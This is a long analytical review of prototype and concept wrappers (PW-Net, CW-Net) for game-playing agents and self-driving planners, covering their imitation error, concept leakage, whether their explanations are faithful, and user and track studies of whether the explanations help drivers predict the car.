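The argument has three steps.

1. Run the original and the imitator side by side with the same luck. Until they first disagree they are in the same states, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at a given step is at most the error rate at that step.
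2. After it, the imitator may be in a state that the training data never covered. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, at most *T* in all.
3. The error rates over all steps add up to *Tε*. Multiplying this by the largest possible loss, *T*, gives *T*²*ε*.

For *T* = 1,000 and *ε* = 0.12, the bound is 1,000² × 0.12 = 120,000. The largest possible loss in a 1,000-step episode is 1,000, so the bound is 120 times too high to be informative. Counting only the steps that remain after the first error halves it to about 60,000, which is still useless. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% of the maximum would require an error rate of 0.0001, or one disagreement in 10,000 moves.

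The bound is a worst case, and the Pong wrappers are far from it. A paddle that moves the wrong way for one frame can usually move back in the next. But agreement alone doesn't guarantee a similar return, so researchers have to run the wrapped agent and measure its reward, as these studies did.

Errors that build up also have a known remedy. Researchers can let the wrapper act, record the states it reaches, label each state with the action the original agent would have taken, and add these examples to the training data. This suits wrappers well because the original agent is always available to provide the labels. Vamshi and Yang recorded only runs in which the original agent was in control.

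### The driving benchmark

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on nuPlan, a large benchmark for self-driving car planners. They used closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated car goes where the planner sends it and the next decision starts from there. Small errors can accumulate in closed-loop simulation, which makes it a fairer test of a wrapper than comparing single decisions.

The original planner was competitive with the best entries to the nuPlan challenge, although it did slightly worse when starting from a stop. CW-Net's results were within 1% of the original's on nearly all measures, and on two error measures it did better by 1.1% and 1.3%. Tomov's article for Motional compares CW-Net with top driving algorithms, but the 1% figure in the preprint is relative to the original planner, which is the right comparison for judging how the wrapper affects performance.

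The preprint gives little evidence on how closely CW-Net matches the original planner. It lists a "ranker accuracy" of 0.94 to 0.95 without defining it. If this is the share of decisions in which CW-Net picks the original planner's trajectory, the two choose differently 5% to 6% of the time. Some of these differences would be trivial, since neighbouring trajectories among the 146 candidates may be nearly identical.

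A difference below 1% can still matter if the measure is close to its maximum. Suppose a planner avoids collisions in 99.0% of simulated scenes and its wrapped version in 98.2%. The scores differ by less than 1%, but the share of scenes with a collision has risen by 80%, from 1.0% to 1.8%. Kenny and colleagues break their results down by type of scenario, which helps, but they don't report repeated runs or any measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell a small real change from noise.

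Road tests cannot fill this gap, because a real car has other systems that can override the planner. When Kenny and colleagues tested a car running the wrapped planner near a cyclist, it stopped every time. They later found that the planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. The car's built-in rules overrode those choices, so a worse planner would have produced the same safe stops.

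### Rare events, unfamiliar scenes and large agents

Averages are a poor guide to rare failures. If an agent completes *n* episodes without an accident, its true accident rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Borzillo and colleagues ran 450 episodes per agent, so even if none had an accident, the true rate could be as high as one in 150. For Vamshi and Yang's 150 episodes, it could be as high as one in 50. Neither study reports the worst single episode, which would be more informative here than the spread between averages of 30 episodes.

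Unfamiliar states are a particular concern for wrappers because of how the similarity score behaves. The old last layer is a weighted sum, so its output keeps growing as the embedding moves further in one direction. A similarity score shrinks towards zero as the state moves away from the prototype. In the construction above, the wrapper followed the original closely for commands between −1 and +1. Suppose an unusual state pushes the original's sum beyond that range, and the game treats anything over +1 as full right:

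| Original sum *x* | What the original car does | Wrapper's command, after tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | full right | 1.00 |
| 2 | full right | 0.19 |
| 3 | full right | 0.05 |

At *x* = 3 the original turns as hard as it can, while the wrapped car drives almost straight. Distillation would correct this if the recordings contained such states, but unfamiliar states are by definition missing from them. The original's reaction to a strange scene may also be wrong, so driving straight is not always worse. But even if the two agents behave the same in every test on ordinary tracks, they can behave completely differently in unfamiliar states.

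Vamshi and Yang report returns from the standard Car Racing game. For their user study, they used a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, on which the agent failed, and showed participants ten failures. Researchers could run the original and wrapped agents on this existing version to see whether they fail in the same places.

Larger networks and larger sets of actions are also untested. Vamshi and Yang describe most of the networks they wrapped as relatively simple, with embeddings of roughly 100 numbers, and they leave much larger sets of actions, such as the vocabulary of a language model, to future work. One difficulty is the size of the wrapper. A language model with an embedding of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 205 million weights in its last layer. A PW-Net with one prototype per word piece, each with its own linear projection to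 50 numbers, would need about 10 billion weights, or 50 times as many, and a person would have 50,000 examples to look through.

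## Are the explanations faithful?

A wrapped agent can perform as well as the original and still give people the wrong reasons for its actions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge uses a program to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge could mistake the explanation for the program's real reasoning and make a decision with legal consequences based on it.

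Human ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched a model's reasoning would already understand the model. Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

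They therefore hold that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any post hoc method. But no agreed test exists. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions vary with the task and the model.

Faithfulness also depends on whether a wrapper's explanation is about the original agent or the wrapped one. Wrappers with different example frames explain the same original agent differently, so their explanations can all be correct only if they describe the wrapped agents. The case for wrappers is much stronger when their explanations are taken to be about the wrapped agents.

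### The argument for wrappers

The argument has three premises.

1. The wrapper computes the action only from its scores.
2. Each score measures what its name describes, such as resemblance to a right turn or the presence of a stopped vehicle.
3. A person can follow how the scores produce the action.

If all three hold, the scores give the reason for the action.

In their *Nature* paper, Kenny and colleagues base the term "causally faithful" on the first premise alone. Kenny told MIT News that this "provides certain guarantees around the explanations".

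The guarantee does not ensure that the names are meaningful. The imagined racing wrapper is causally faithful in this sense, even though it passes steering, gas and brake through under the meaningless names "bend", "obstacle" and "straight road".

### Do the scores alone determine the action?

PW-Net and the main version of CW-Net satisfy the first premise by construction, since it is the third condition for counting as a wrapper.

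According to the formulas in the *Nature* paper, CW-Net's new reward layer *R*′ uses the concept classifier's raw scores, or logits. The display, however, shows percentages computed from these logits, and the conversion loses information. A sigmoid turns a logit of −5 into 0.7% and a logit of −10 into 0.005%, so a driver would see "under 1%" for both, while *R*′ could treat them very differently. A softmax loses more. Logits of 2 and 0 for two competing concepts give 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 12 and 10.

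The guarantee also doesn't extend to the car that stopped beside parked vehicles, because it was running the parallel version. When the driver moved the car further from the parked vehicles, the "close to another vehicle" score fell and the car set off. This doesn't show that the score mattered, because moving the car also changed the embedding, which both the classifier and the old reward layer take as input. The score and the car's behaviour could therefore change together without either affecting the other.

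Kenny and colleagues include the parallel version because it is simpler, and they cite evidence that such explanations often work well. Tomov makes no exception for it in the Motional article: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The stops for the cyclist are another exception, because they came from the car's built-in safety rules. A faithful explanation of the planner does not explain what the car does when other systems overrule the planner.

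A person drove on public roads in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background. Kenny and colleagues then selected clips in which the human's driving happened to resemble the planner's odd behaviour, such as waiting beside other vehicles. The scores in those clips had no influence on the car, so at most they describe what the planner was responding to.

### Does closeness to an example mean resemblance?

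PW-Net's explanations depend on the network's similarity scores matching a person's judgment of which situations are alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this for ProtoPNet, the bird classifier whose similarity formula PW-Net adopted.

In their first experiment, they took a correctly classified photo in which the network had matched a stored bird's head to the head in the picture. To move this match, they changed pixels in the relevant patches by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. The network then matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than before, and still named the correct species.

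The second experiment needed no deliberate attack. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photos of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if photos came from different sources, and trained the network on all 200. They then tested it on photos of the compressed species with and without compression. The two versions look nearly identical to people, but similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell when the compression was missing. The network had learned to treat compression as part of the resemblance, which a heat map over the bird's wing doesn't show.

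Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution, but say that prototype networks usually give understandable decisions. Training on perturbed images makes the matches more robust but lowers accuracy somewhat. Chen and colleagues found that the nearest matches to a prototype generally share a meaning. For example, the nearest matches to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses.

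Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* that ProtoPNet often learns prototypes that match the background, or match the head in one photo and the wing in another. They paid workers to rate 700 pairs of photos and prototypes, trained a model on 500 of the ratings to predict which matches people prefer, and used it to adjust or replace poor prototypes. Accuracy fell at first but recovered when they retrained the network, including its image-processing layers. A wrapper could not copy the whole procedure because its encoder has to stay frozen.

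PW-Net is harder to check than ProtoPNet, because it marks no matching region that could expose an error like the head on the stomach.

PW-Net's training objective also does not favour resemblances that people can see, because it measures only how closely the wrapper copies the original agent's actions. In the hand-made racing wrapper described earlier, whose projections compute twice the old steering command, "resembles a right turn" means only that the old layer would have steered right. Suppose one car is taking a gentle right bend, and another is correcting after drifting left on a straight road. If the original agent would steer at +0.5 in both cases, both cars have a "right turn" score of 0.69. The display would show both drivers the same stored bend, but the driver on the straight road would see no similarity.

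Choosing the example frames by hand doesn't prevent this, because it changes only the picture displayed, and training still determines what the score measures.

### How a concept score can carry more than its name

Concept scores can fail in a similar way, through leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as information in the soft scores, meaning scores between 0 and 1, that helps to predict the answer and is missing from the yes-or-no concepts:

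leakage = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

Here *y* is the answer, *c* is the yes-or-no concept and *ĉ* is the soft score. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The formula gives how much knowing the score reduces our uncertainty about the answer when we already know the concept.

A racing wrapper could have a single concept, "sharp bend ahead", whose classifier gives 0.51 for every left bend, 0.53 for every right bend and 0.10 for a straight road. The final stage drives straight if the score is below 0.5 and otherwise steers at 100 × (score − 0.52), where −1 is full left and +1 is full right.

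| Situation | True label | Score | Steering | Score after rounding | Steering after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | 1 | 0.51 | −1 (full left) | 1 | +48, so full right |
| Right bend | 1 | 0.53 | +1 (full right) | 1 | +48, so full right |
| Straight road | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrapper always steers correctly, using only the concept score. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier also detects every bend and raises no false alarms. But the concept's name is misleading, because a driver who sees "sharp bend ahead: 51%" would think the car is unsure about the bend, when the second decimal place encodes the instruction to turn left.

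If the three situations are equally common, knowing the true label leaves an average of 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the steering, because a bend could be to the left or right. Knowing the score leaves none, so the leakage is 0.67 bits.

A concept loss would discourage these particular values, since a confident classifier should give a bend a score near 1, but scores near 1 can also leak information. If the classifier gives left bends 0.97 and right bends 0.99, the ordinary losses are 0.030 and 0.010, so the penalty for keeping the two scores apart is very small. CW-Net's focal loss makes it even smaller. With γ set to 2, the losses are about 0.00003 and 0.000001, compared with 0.16 for a score of 0.51, so training does almost nothing to remove small differences between confident scores.

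### Evidence that real concept scores leak

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, repeated Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray task but gave each network only one of the ten clinical concepts. A single concept is a poor predictor of the grade. A model given the true value of the tenth concept had a typical error of 0.80. A network that trained its concept score and its grading together, as CW-Net trains its two new layers, had an error of 0.44 with the same concept, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten. The score must have contained much more information than the concept itself.

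Training the concept classifier first and the final stage afterwards reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", after removing every four and five from the data, so the correct answer to both was always no. They then froze this classifier and trained a second network to tell from its scores whether a digit was odd or even. With the true concept labels, the second network could only have guessed, and would have been right 50% of the time. With the scores, it was right 69% of the time. The scores helped because they depend on how far an image lies from the classifier's decision boundary, which varies from digit to digit. Freezing the planner's encoder, as CW-Net does, does not by itself stop the final stage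 from using this extra information.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues also built a task whose answer depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and gave a network concepts for only two of them. With the true values of these two, a model scored 0.875 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained network scored 0.999, because its two concept scores also carried information about the third quantity. Adding an unnamed unit for the missing information did not reliably keep that information out of the named scores.

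Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed a way to measure the effect for a single concept *i*:

CTL(*i*) = max(0, (I(*ĉ*(*i*), *y*) − I(*c*(*i*), *y*)) / H(*y*))

I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The measure compares how much information the learned score and the true concept each give about the answer. It is 0 when the score gives no more information than the concept, and at most 1. For the racing example, it is (1.58 − 0.92) / 1.58, or about 0.42.

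Parisini and colleagues also showed that concept accuracy cannot detect leakage. On images of simple 3D shapes, two networks predicted the concepts and the answers perfectly. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true values, one network stayed perfect, while the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points.

Their experiments identified four conditions that increase leakage, and CW-Net meets most of them.

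| Condition | What Parisini and colleagues found | CW-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training on the concepts | leakage falls as the weight on concepts rises, but not to zero | gives the concept loss and the driving loss equal weight |
| Scores that can express more than the labels | logits leak more than probabilities | has yes-or-no labels, and *R*′ reads logits |
| An incomplete list of concepts | more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons | has 8 concepts in one dataset and 10 in the other |
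| A final stage too simple for the task | more leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons | uses a multilayer network, which should reduce this pressure |

These are risk factors, and the networks that Parisini and colleagues tested did not drive cars. Kenny and colleagues do not report measuring leakage in CW-Net.

### How can CW-Net drive so well with imprecise concepts?

On average, fewer than one in four of CW-Net's concept detections are correct, yet its driving performance is within about 1% of the original planner's. Either the car needs only a few concepts and those few are accurate, or the concept scores contain useful information that the concept names do not describe.

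Some evidence supports the idea that a few concepts suffice. Most of the candidate trajectories differ in how far the car travels along its route, so the planner is largely choosing a speed, and the classifier recognises the concept SLOW far better than the average concept. A score with poor precision at one threshold can still be useful, because it can rank situations correctly even if it exceeds 50% too often.

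But this explanation would make the concepts less informative. Five of the eight concepts in the first dataset (LEFT, RIGHT, STRAIGHT, STOP and SLOW) and three of the ten in the second describe what the car itself is doing. If the car slows down because its SLOW score is high, the explanation is faithful, but it repeats the action instead of giving a reason for it.

The labels provide an argument for the other possibility. Kenny and colleagues pair each recorded scenario with its 146 candidate trajectories, which turns 500,000 scenarios into 73 million training examples. Their label definitions describe the scenario, not what would happen along a particular candidate. If all 146 candidates share the scenario's labels, the car's preference for one trajectory over another must come from differences that the labels don't describe, as the conflict between CW-Net's two losses showed.

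These differences might still make sense. The embedding describes a scene together with a candidate trajectory, so the classifier could have learned to score how typical the combination is of a label. A trajectory that rolls gently up to a parked van might look more like "approaching stopped vehicle" than one that swerves round it. That would reasonably extend the label's meaning. Whether the classifier does this could be checked, but not with the existing labels, because no one labelled the candidates separately.

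The scores therefore probably contain information that their labels don't describe, at least when they rank candidates within a scene. How much this misleads a driver is unknown.

Kenny and colleagues expect low accuracy to become less of a problem as better-trained planners separate concepts more clearly. They also argue that a concept with low accuracy is often particularly useful, because it can reveal why the car behaves badly. When the "approaching stopped vehicle" score peaked on an empty stretch of track and the car braked, they concluded that it braked because the planner had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle.

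The reply is a good answer to anyone who expects the scores to describe the road correctly, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken planner should contain the mistake. It doesn't address leakage, though, because it relies on the score meaning "stopped vehicle" inside the planner even when no vehicle is there. Joint training could give the score another meaning, since *R*′ has to copy the original planner's stops, and this is easier if the score rises whenever the original planner would stop. The unit called "approaching stopped vehicle" may therefore have come to mean partly "brake here". Kenny and colleagues found that the car tended to slow down when this score rose above 50%, but we would expect that under either meaning.

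With so many false detections, it is also hard to tell the planner's mistakes from the classifier's, the same ambiguity as in the BIKE score. The expected improvement in concept accuracy would help with false detections, but Parisini and colleagues' two perfect classifiers show that higher accuracy does not necessarily reduce leakage.

### Can a person follow how scores become actions?

PW-Net does well here, because its hand-set weights let anyone who can add check the calculation.

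CW-Net's reward layer *R*′ is a multilayer network, so a concept has no fixed effect. Its influence can depend on all the other scores. Suppose the network had learned to compute a reward of 10 × ASV × CLOSE, where ASV is the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" and CLOSE is the score for "close to another vehicle". A candidate that stops has 0.8 on both and a reward of 6.4. A candidate that keeps going has 0.2 on both and a reward of 0.4. To find out how much each concept contributed to the difference of 6.0, we could change the scores of the losing candidate one at a time:

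| Order of change | Gain from ASV | Gain from CLOSE |
|---|---|---|
| ASV first | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| CLOSE first | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Depending on the order, the same concept accounts for a fifth or four fifths of the difference, and neither answer is wrong. Some methods average over the possible orders, but the average is an extra post hoc explanation of *R*′, and the wrapper was supposed to make such explanations unnecessary.

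The display also omits the scores of the 145 rejected trajectories, which a driver would need to identify the reason for the choice.

People learn to read CW-Net's scores through experience. For their later study, Kenny and colleagues used thresholds from the track data, counting "approaching stopped vehicle" as active above 50% but "close to another vehicle" as active only above 94%. A driver who saw 80% for closeness and expected a stop would probably be wrong. Drivers can learn the right threshold, but they could also learn to predict the car's behavior from an unfaithful signal.

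Simplifying the final stage can make the scores less likely to mean what their names suggest. Parisini and colleagues found that a linear final stage, which a person can read, tends to increase leakage when the task is not a simple sum of the concepts, because the classifier then has to build the missing complexity into the scores. PW-Net's fixed sums may similarly push complexity into its projections.

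### What remains hidden in the encoder

Even if all three premises held, the encoder would stay as opaque as before. In CW-Net, the frozen part includes a transformer for the scene, a recurrent network for the trajectories and another transformer layer that combines the two.

Studies of image classifiers suggest that a concept score may not depend on the part of the picture that the concept describes. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to find which pixels affected each concept score in networks that identify birds. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise found that the important regions generally differed from those a person would choose, and that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps. Someone who looked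 at only one map could easily believe that the network had used the right part of the picture.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that saliency methods may be poorly suited to these networks. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that in the bird data, every photo of a species has the same concept labels, even for features the photo doesn't show. A network can hardly learn to look at the leg if a photo is labelled "yellow leg" when a branch hides the leg. CW-Net avoids this particular fault because its labels come from individual scenarios.

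### Tests that would decide

Three experiments would show whether CW-Net's scores measure what their names suggest. Kenny and colleagues report none of them, but engineers could run all three in simulation.

| Test | Expected result if the names are accurate | Expected result if hidden information does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one concept score | the behaviour changes as the name implies | the behaviour changes in ways unrelated to the name |
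| Round every score to 0 or 1 | the car drives nearly as well | driving gets much worse |
| Train on scrambled labels | driving gets worse | the car drives nearly as well |

To test whether the concept made the car brake for a vehicle that wasn't there, an engineer could replay the scene, set "approaching stopped vehicle" to a low value for all 146 candidates and let *R*′ choose again. When the researchers removed the traffic cone on the track, they changed the scene and not the score, so they ruled out the cone but did not test the concept. If the planner still chose to stop after the score was lowered, the concept was not the reason. If it drove on, the score did cause the stop, but the unit might mean "brake here" rather than "approaching stopped vehicle". To check, the engineer could look at scenes where the car stops for a red light with no vehicle ahead. If the score is high there too,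 and lowering it makes the car run the light, the unit's name is wrong.

The engineer would have to choose the low value carefully, since −5 and −10 look the same on the display but may lead to different rewards. Parisini and colleagues add that this kind of test is one-sided. In ordinary concept bottleneck models, a fall in performance when true values replace the scores shows leakage, but good performance doesn't rule it out.

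Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 removes any extra information, such as a steering command, hidden in its decimals. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concept labels were unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores but fell to about 50%, which is chance for that task, after rounding.

For CW-Net, the first dataset has three directions, two speeds and three yes-or-no concepts, so rounding leaves 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 possible combinations. With 146 candidate trajectories, at least four would share a combination and therefore a reward. Some ties would be harmless because neighbouring trajectories are nearly identical, so a fair comparison would measure how well the car drives rather than how often it picks exactly the same trajectory. *R*′ would also need retraining on the rounded scores. A moderate drop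 in driving performance would be hard to interpret, because rounding also destroys legitimate information, such as the difference between a 20% and a 40% chance of a stopped vehicle. Nor would rounding fully solve the problem, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could capture more about the data than they expected.

The engineer could scramble the labels among the training scenarios, so that "approaching stopped vehicle" belongs to a random collection of scenes, and train the two new layers again in the same way. The concept names would then be meaningless. If the scrambled wrapper also drove within 1% of the original planner, CW-Net's good driving would be no evidence that its concepts matter. This result would show that a wrapper of this design can drive without meaningful concepts, but it would not prove that the real wrapper leaks.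 The test needs only one more training run of two small layers.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should measure faithfulness by degree, and separately for different models, tasks and kinds of input, because a single counterexample can disprove almost any claim that a method is perfectly faithful. The three tests suit this approach. They might show that a wrapper is reliable about stopped vehicles but unreliable about closeness, and knowing that would be more useful to a safety driver than one verdict on the whole system.

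PW-Net needs a different test because its scores have no labels to scramble. An experimenter could alter the picture of the track and record how the similarity scores change. Painting out the bend should lower the "right turn" score by a lot, while changing the speed indicator at the bottom of the screen should hardly affect it. If the opposite happened, the stored picture of a right turn would mislead people about what the score depends on.

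## Do the explanations help people predict the agent?

Finding out whether an explanation helps a driver takes experiments with people, even when the explanation is faithful. Researchers have run several, from questionnaires about a racing game to tests in a real car.

### Why prediction is the measure

A safety driver in a self-driving car takes over when the car makes a mistake. To do this in time, the driver needs a mental model of the car that predicts what it is about to do. Researchers can measure how accurate this model is by asking people to predict the car's behaviour and comparing their predictions with what the car does. Asking people how well they understand the car doesn't measure accuracy, because they can be confident and wrong.

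The test has to include failures as well as successes. If an agent handles 95 out of 100 situations, a person who always predicts success is right 95 times but never knows when to take over. Someone who always expects failure takes over 95 times unnecessarily, so their trust is poorly calibrated too.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) describes a more demanding test, in which people supervised an agent playing Pong and could make mistakes if they misunderstood it. Before the test, some participants saw the agent's critical states, where its choice of action matters a great deal. Others read only that the agent wins 95% of the time. The researchers asked participants to rate their trust on a five-point scale and recorded when they took control. In a state that people consider critical, taking control was correct if the agent either did not treat the state as critical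 or would have chosen the wrong action.

The comparison group matters too. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) cites earlier findings that even placebo explanations, which contain no helpful information, have positive effects. A group that receives explanations may therefore do better than a group that receives none, whatever the explanations contain.

### Predicting a racing car

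In their 2023 user study, Kenny and colleagues compared PW-Net with black-box agents and standard interpretability methods, and found benefits for trust calibration and task performance. The comparison with other methods separates the benefit of prototypes from the benefit of receiving any explanation at all. Vamshi and Yang summarise the result as showing that hand-picked prototypes helped users predict both successes and failures.

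Vamshi and Yang then ran their own study, using prototypes that their algorithm had chosen. They showed the same 20 scenes from the racing game to two groups of 25 people. The agent drove safely in all ten scenes from the standard game and failed in all ten from the modified game with red obstacles. Participants predicted on a five-point scale whether the car would operate safely in each scene. One group also saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned to complete the track as fast as possible "by learning from millions of simulations" and that no explanation was available.

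The two groups gave similar ratings to the familiar scenes. On the unfamiliar scenes, the prototype group's ratings were more accurate, while the other group tended to overestimate safety. This pattern counts in favour of prototypes, because if they simply made people more suspicious, the prototype group's ratings should have been lower on the familiar scenes too.

Vamshi and Yang present the ratings as plots and report no significance test. With 25 people in each group, chance can produce a noticeable gap between the groups. If people's average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap would have to exceed about 0.28 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, or about 0.57 points if the standard deviation were 1 point.

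The choice of scenes causes a bigger problem, because every familiar scene ended safely and every unfamiliar one ended in failure. The table shows how many predictions three hypothetical people would get right on ten scenes of each possible kind. Vamshi and Yang used only the kinds in the first two columns.

| Person | Familiar, agent succeeds | Unfamiliar, agent fails | Unfamiliar, agent succeeds | Familiar, agent fails |
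|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the agent everywhere | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Doubts it in any unfamiliar scene | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Understands the agent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Participants could get full marks in this study by doubting the agent in any unfamiliar scene, without understanding the agent. Prototypes could easily encourage this cruder strategy, since they show ordinary stretches of track and a scene with a red obstacle looks like none of them. Noticing the difference is useful, but four random frames from the standard game might have helped just as much. The other group's text may also have widened the gap between the groups, because "millions of simulations" sounds reassuring.

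It is also unclear whether participants were predicting the failures of the original agent or the wrapped one. Vamshi and Yang write that they evaluated the pretrained agent in both kinds of scene for the study, which suggests that participants saw the original agent drive. But the prototypes explain the wrapped agent, which may behave differently from the original in unfamiliar scenes, where similarity scores shrink.

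Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well each prototype represented its manoeuvre. They slightly preferred hand-picked frames, but Vamshi and Yang call the difference marginal and conclude that their own prototypes are comparably interpretable. No group predicted the agent's behaviour from hand-picked prototypes, so the study doesn't compare the two kinds on prediction, the measure that matters most.

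The researchers also did not test people on the agents that most need automatic selection, such as the one for *Humanoid Standup*. They chose the racing game because non-experts understand driving.

### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver switched on self-driving mode at the start of each test, took over if the car drove unsafely, and drove manually between tests. A support engineer and the researcher directing the tests rode along. The dashboard showed a map of the detected objects, the planned path and the concept scores as percentages.

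They describe three situations in which the driver misunderstood why the car had stopped.

| The car stopped | Driver's first explanation | Concept scores | What the team did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just before a pick-up and drop-off zone | the zone | "close to another vehicle" was high | the driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles | the score fell and the car set off |
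| beside a traffic cone | the cone | "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked | they removed the cone | the car stopped in the same place |
| for a cyclist | the planner had taken the cyclist into account | "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | the driver started self-driving mode at lower speeds | later analysis showed that a backup system had braked |

The stop near the parked vehicles involved the parallel version of CW-Net, so the score didn't cause it. The score could still have warned the driver, but it is only useful as a warning if it reliably goes together with stops. Kenny and colleagues fitted the score against the car's speed across their tests. They report that the intercept, the fitted score at a speed of zero, accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this event. But if the fit included recordings of this event, it only describes the event and doesn't show that the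 driver could foresee another one.

Removing the traffic cone was a counterfactual test, which means changing one thing to see whether the outcome changes. Kenny and colleagues aligned the runs with and without the cone in time, then measured the distance between their curves. It was 1.12 for the stopped-vehicle score and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. The cone was not needed for the stop, so the driver's first explanation was wrong.

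The driver could have moved the cone without a wrapper, but had no particular reason to try it until the score pointed to a different cause. Kenny told MIT News that real-time data "lets you test the system during deployment". This helps engineers even if the name of the concept turns out to be inaccurate, but it doesn't show that the driver could predict the next phantom stop, a stop for something that isn't there. To show that, the team would have had to take the car to new places and ask the driver to predict from the score whether it would brake.

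The cyclist tests are the most relevant to safety because the driver became more cautious during them. In each test, the driver approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving mode at whatever speed felt safe. That speed determined how fast the car then drove. In the first round, the car took a running start from far back. The driver noticed over time that the cyclist score stayed low, so in the second round the driver started from a standstill, closer to the cyclist. This caution was justified, because the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist.

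The driver's predictions could not have improved here. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, so the driver predicted correctly even while mistakenly believing that the planner had noticed the cyclist. The better mental model would help in cases that did not occur on the track, such as a failure of the backup system. An experiment that only asked the driver to predict the car's next action would have missed this benefit.

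The change in the driver's behaviour may also have had other causes. Repeatedly driving at a cyclist could make anyone more careful, as could having the person directing the research in the car. Kenny and colleagues had no comparison driver who did the same tests without the concept scores. The weak classifier might have given the same low score to a planner that did account for cyclists, in which case the driver would have been needlessly cautious.

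Kenny and colleagues describe a single driver, although MIT News refers at one point to "safety drivers". They also selected the three situations because the explanations proved beneficial in them. They saw the planner's weakness when starting from a stop as a chance to study explanations of undesirable behaviour. They had good reason to look for odd behaviour, because explanations can help most when the driver can't already predict what the car will do.

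However, this selection makes it impossible to say how often the explanations help. Nobody reports how many other stops there were, or how many times the scores misled the driver. Suppose one stop in 20 is surprising, and the explanation raises the share of correct predictions on those stops from 30% to 70% but changes nothing elsewhere. The share over all stops then rises by only two percentage points, while an experiment made up entirely of surprising stops would show a gain of 40. The smaller gain may still be worthwhile, since surprising stops are the dangerous ones.

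### Asking 120 people about the driver's beliefs

Kenny and colleagues followed the track tests with an online study of 120 people to check that their findings were statistically significant. Participants took the driver's place in a simulation of the main events from the three situations. One group received CW-Net's explanation for each situation, and the other received a generic explanation. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief, for example that the car had stopped because of the cone.

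On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations (standard deviation 1.63) and 5.46 with the generic ones (standard deviation 0.89). The 2.09-point difference is 1.58 times the typical spread of the ratings, a very large effect for a study of this kind. It was statistically significant (*t*-test, *p* < 0.001), and the CW-Net group gave significantly lower ratings in all three situations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the CW-Net group would agree less with the driver than one from the other group about 87% of the time.

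A rating of 4 is neutral, so on average the group that saw CW-Net's explanations disagreed only slightly with the driver. If their ratings followed a bell curve, about a third of the group would still have leaned towards the mistaken belief.

Kenny and colleagues gave the comparison group a generic explanation to balance cognitive load between the groups, which also guards against the placebo effect described above. But the generic explanation gave people no reason to doubt the driver, while CW-Net's explanation gave a different cause. It is not surprising, then, that people who read that the planner had detected a stopped vehicle were less inclined to blame the cone. They might have doubted the cone just as much if the explanation had been false.

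Giving a third group specific but wrong explanations, such as a high cyclist score when the car stopped beside the cone, could have tested this. If these explanations had lowered agreement as much as the correct ones did, the experiment would have measured people's willingness to believe a dashboard. A better result with the correct explanations would have been evidence that their content matters.

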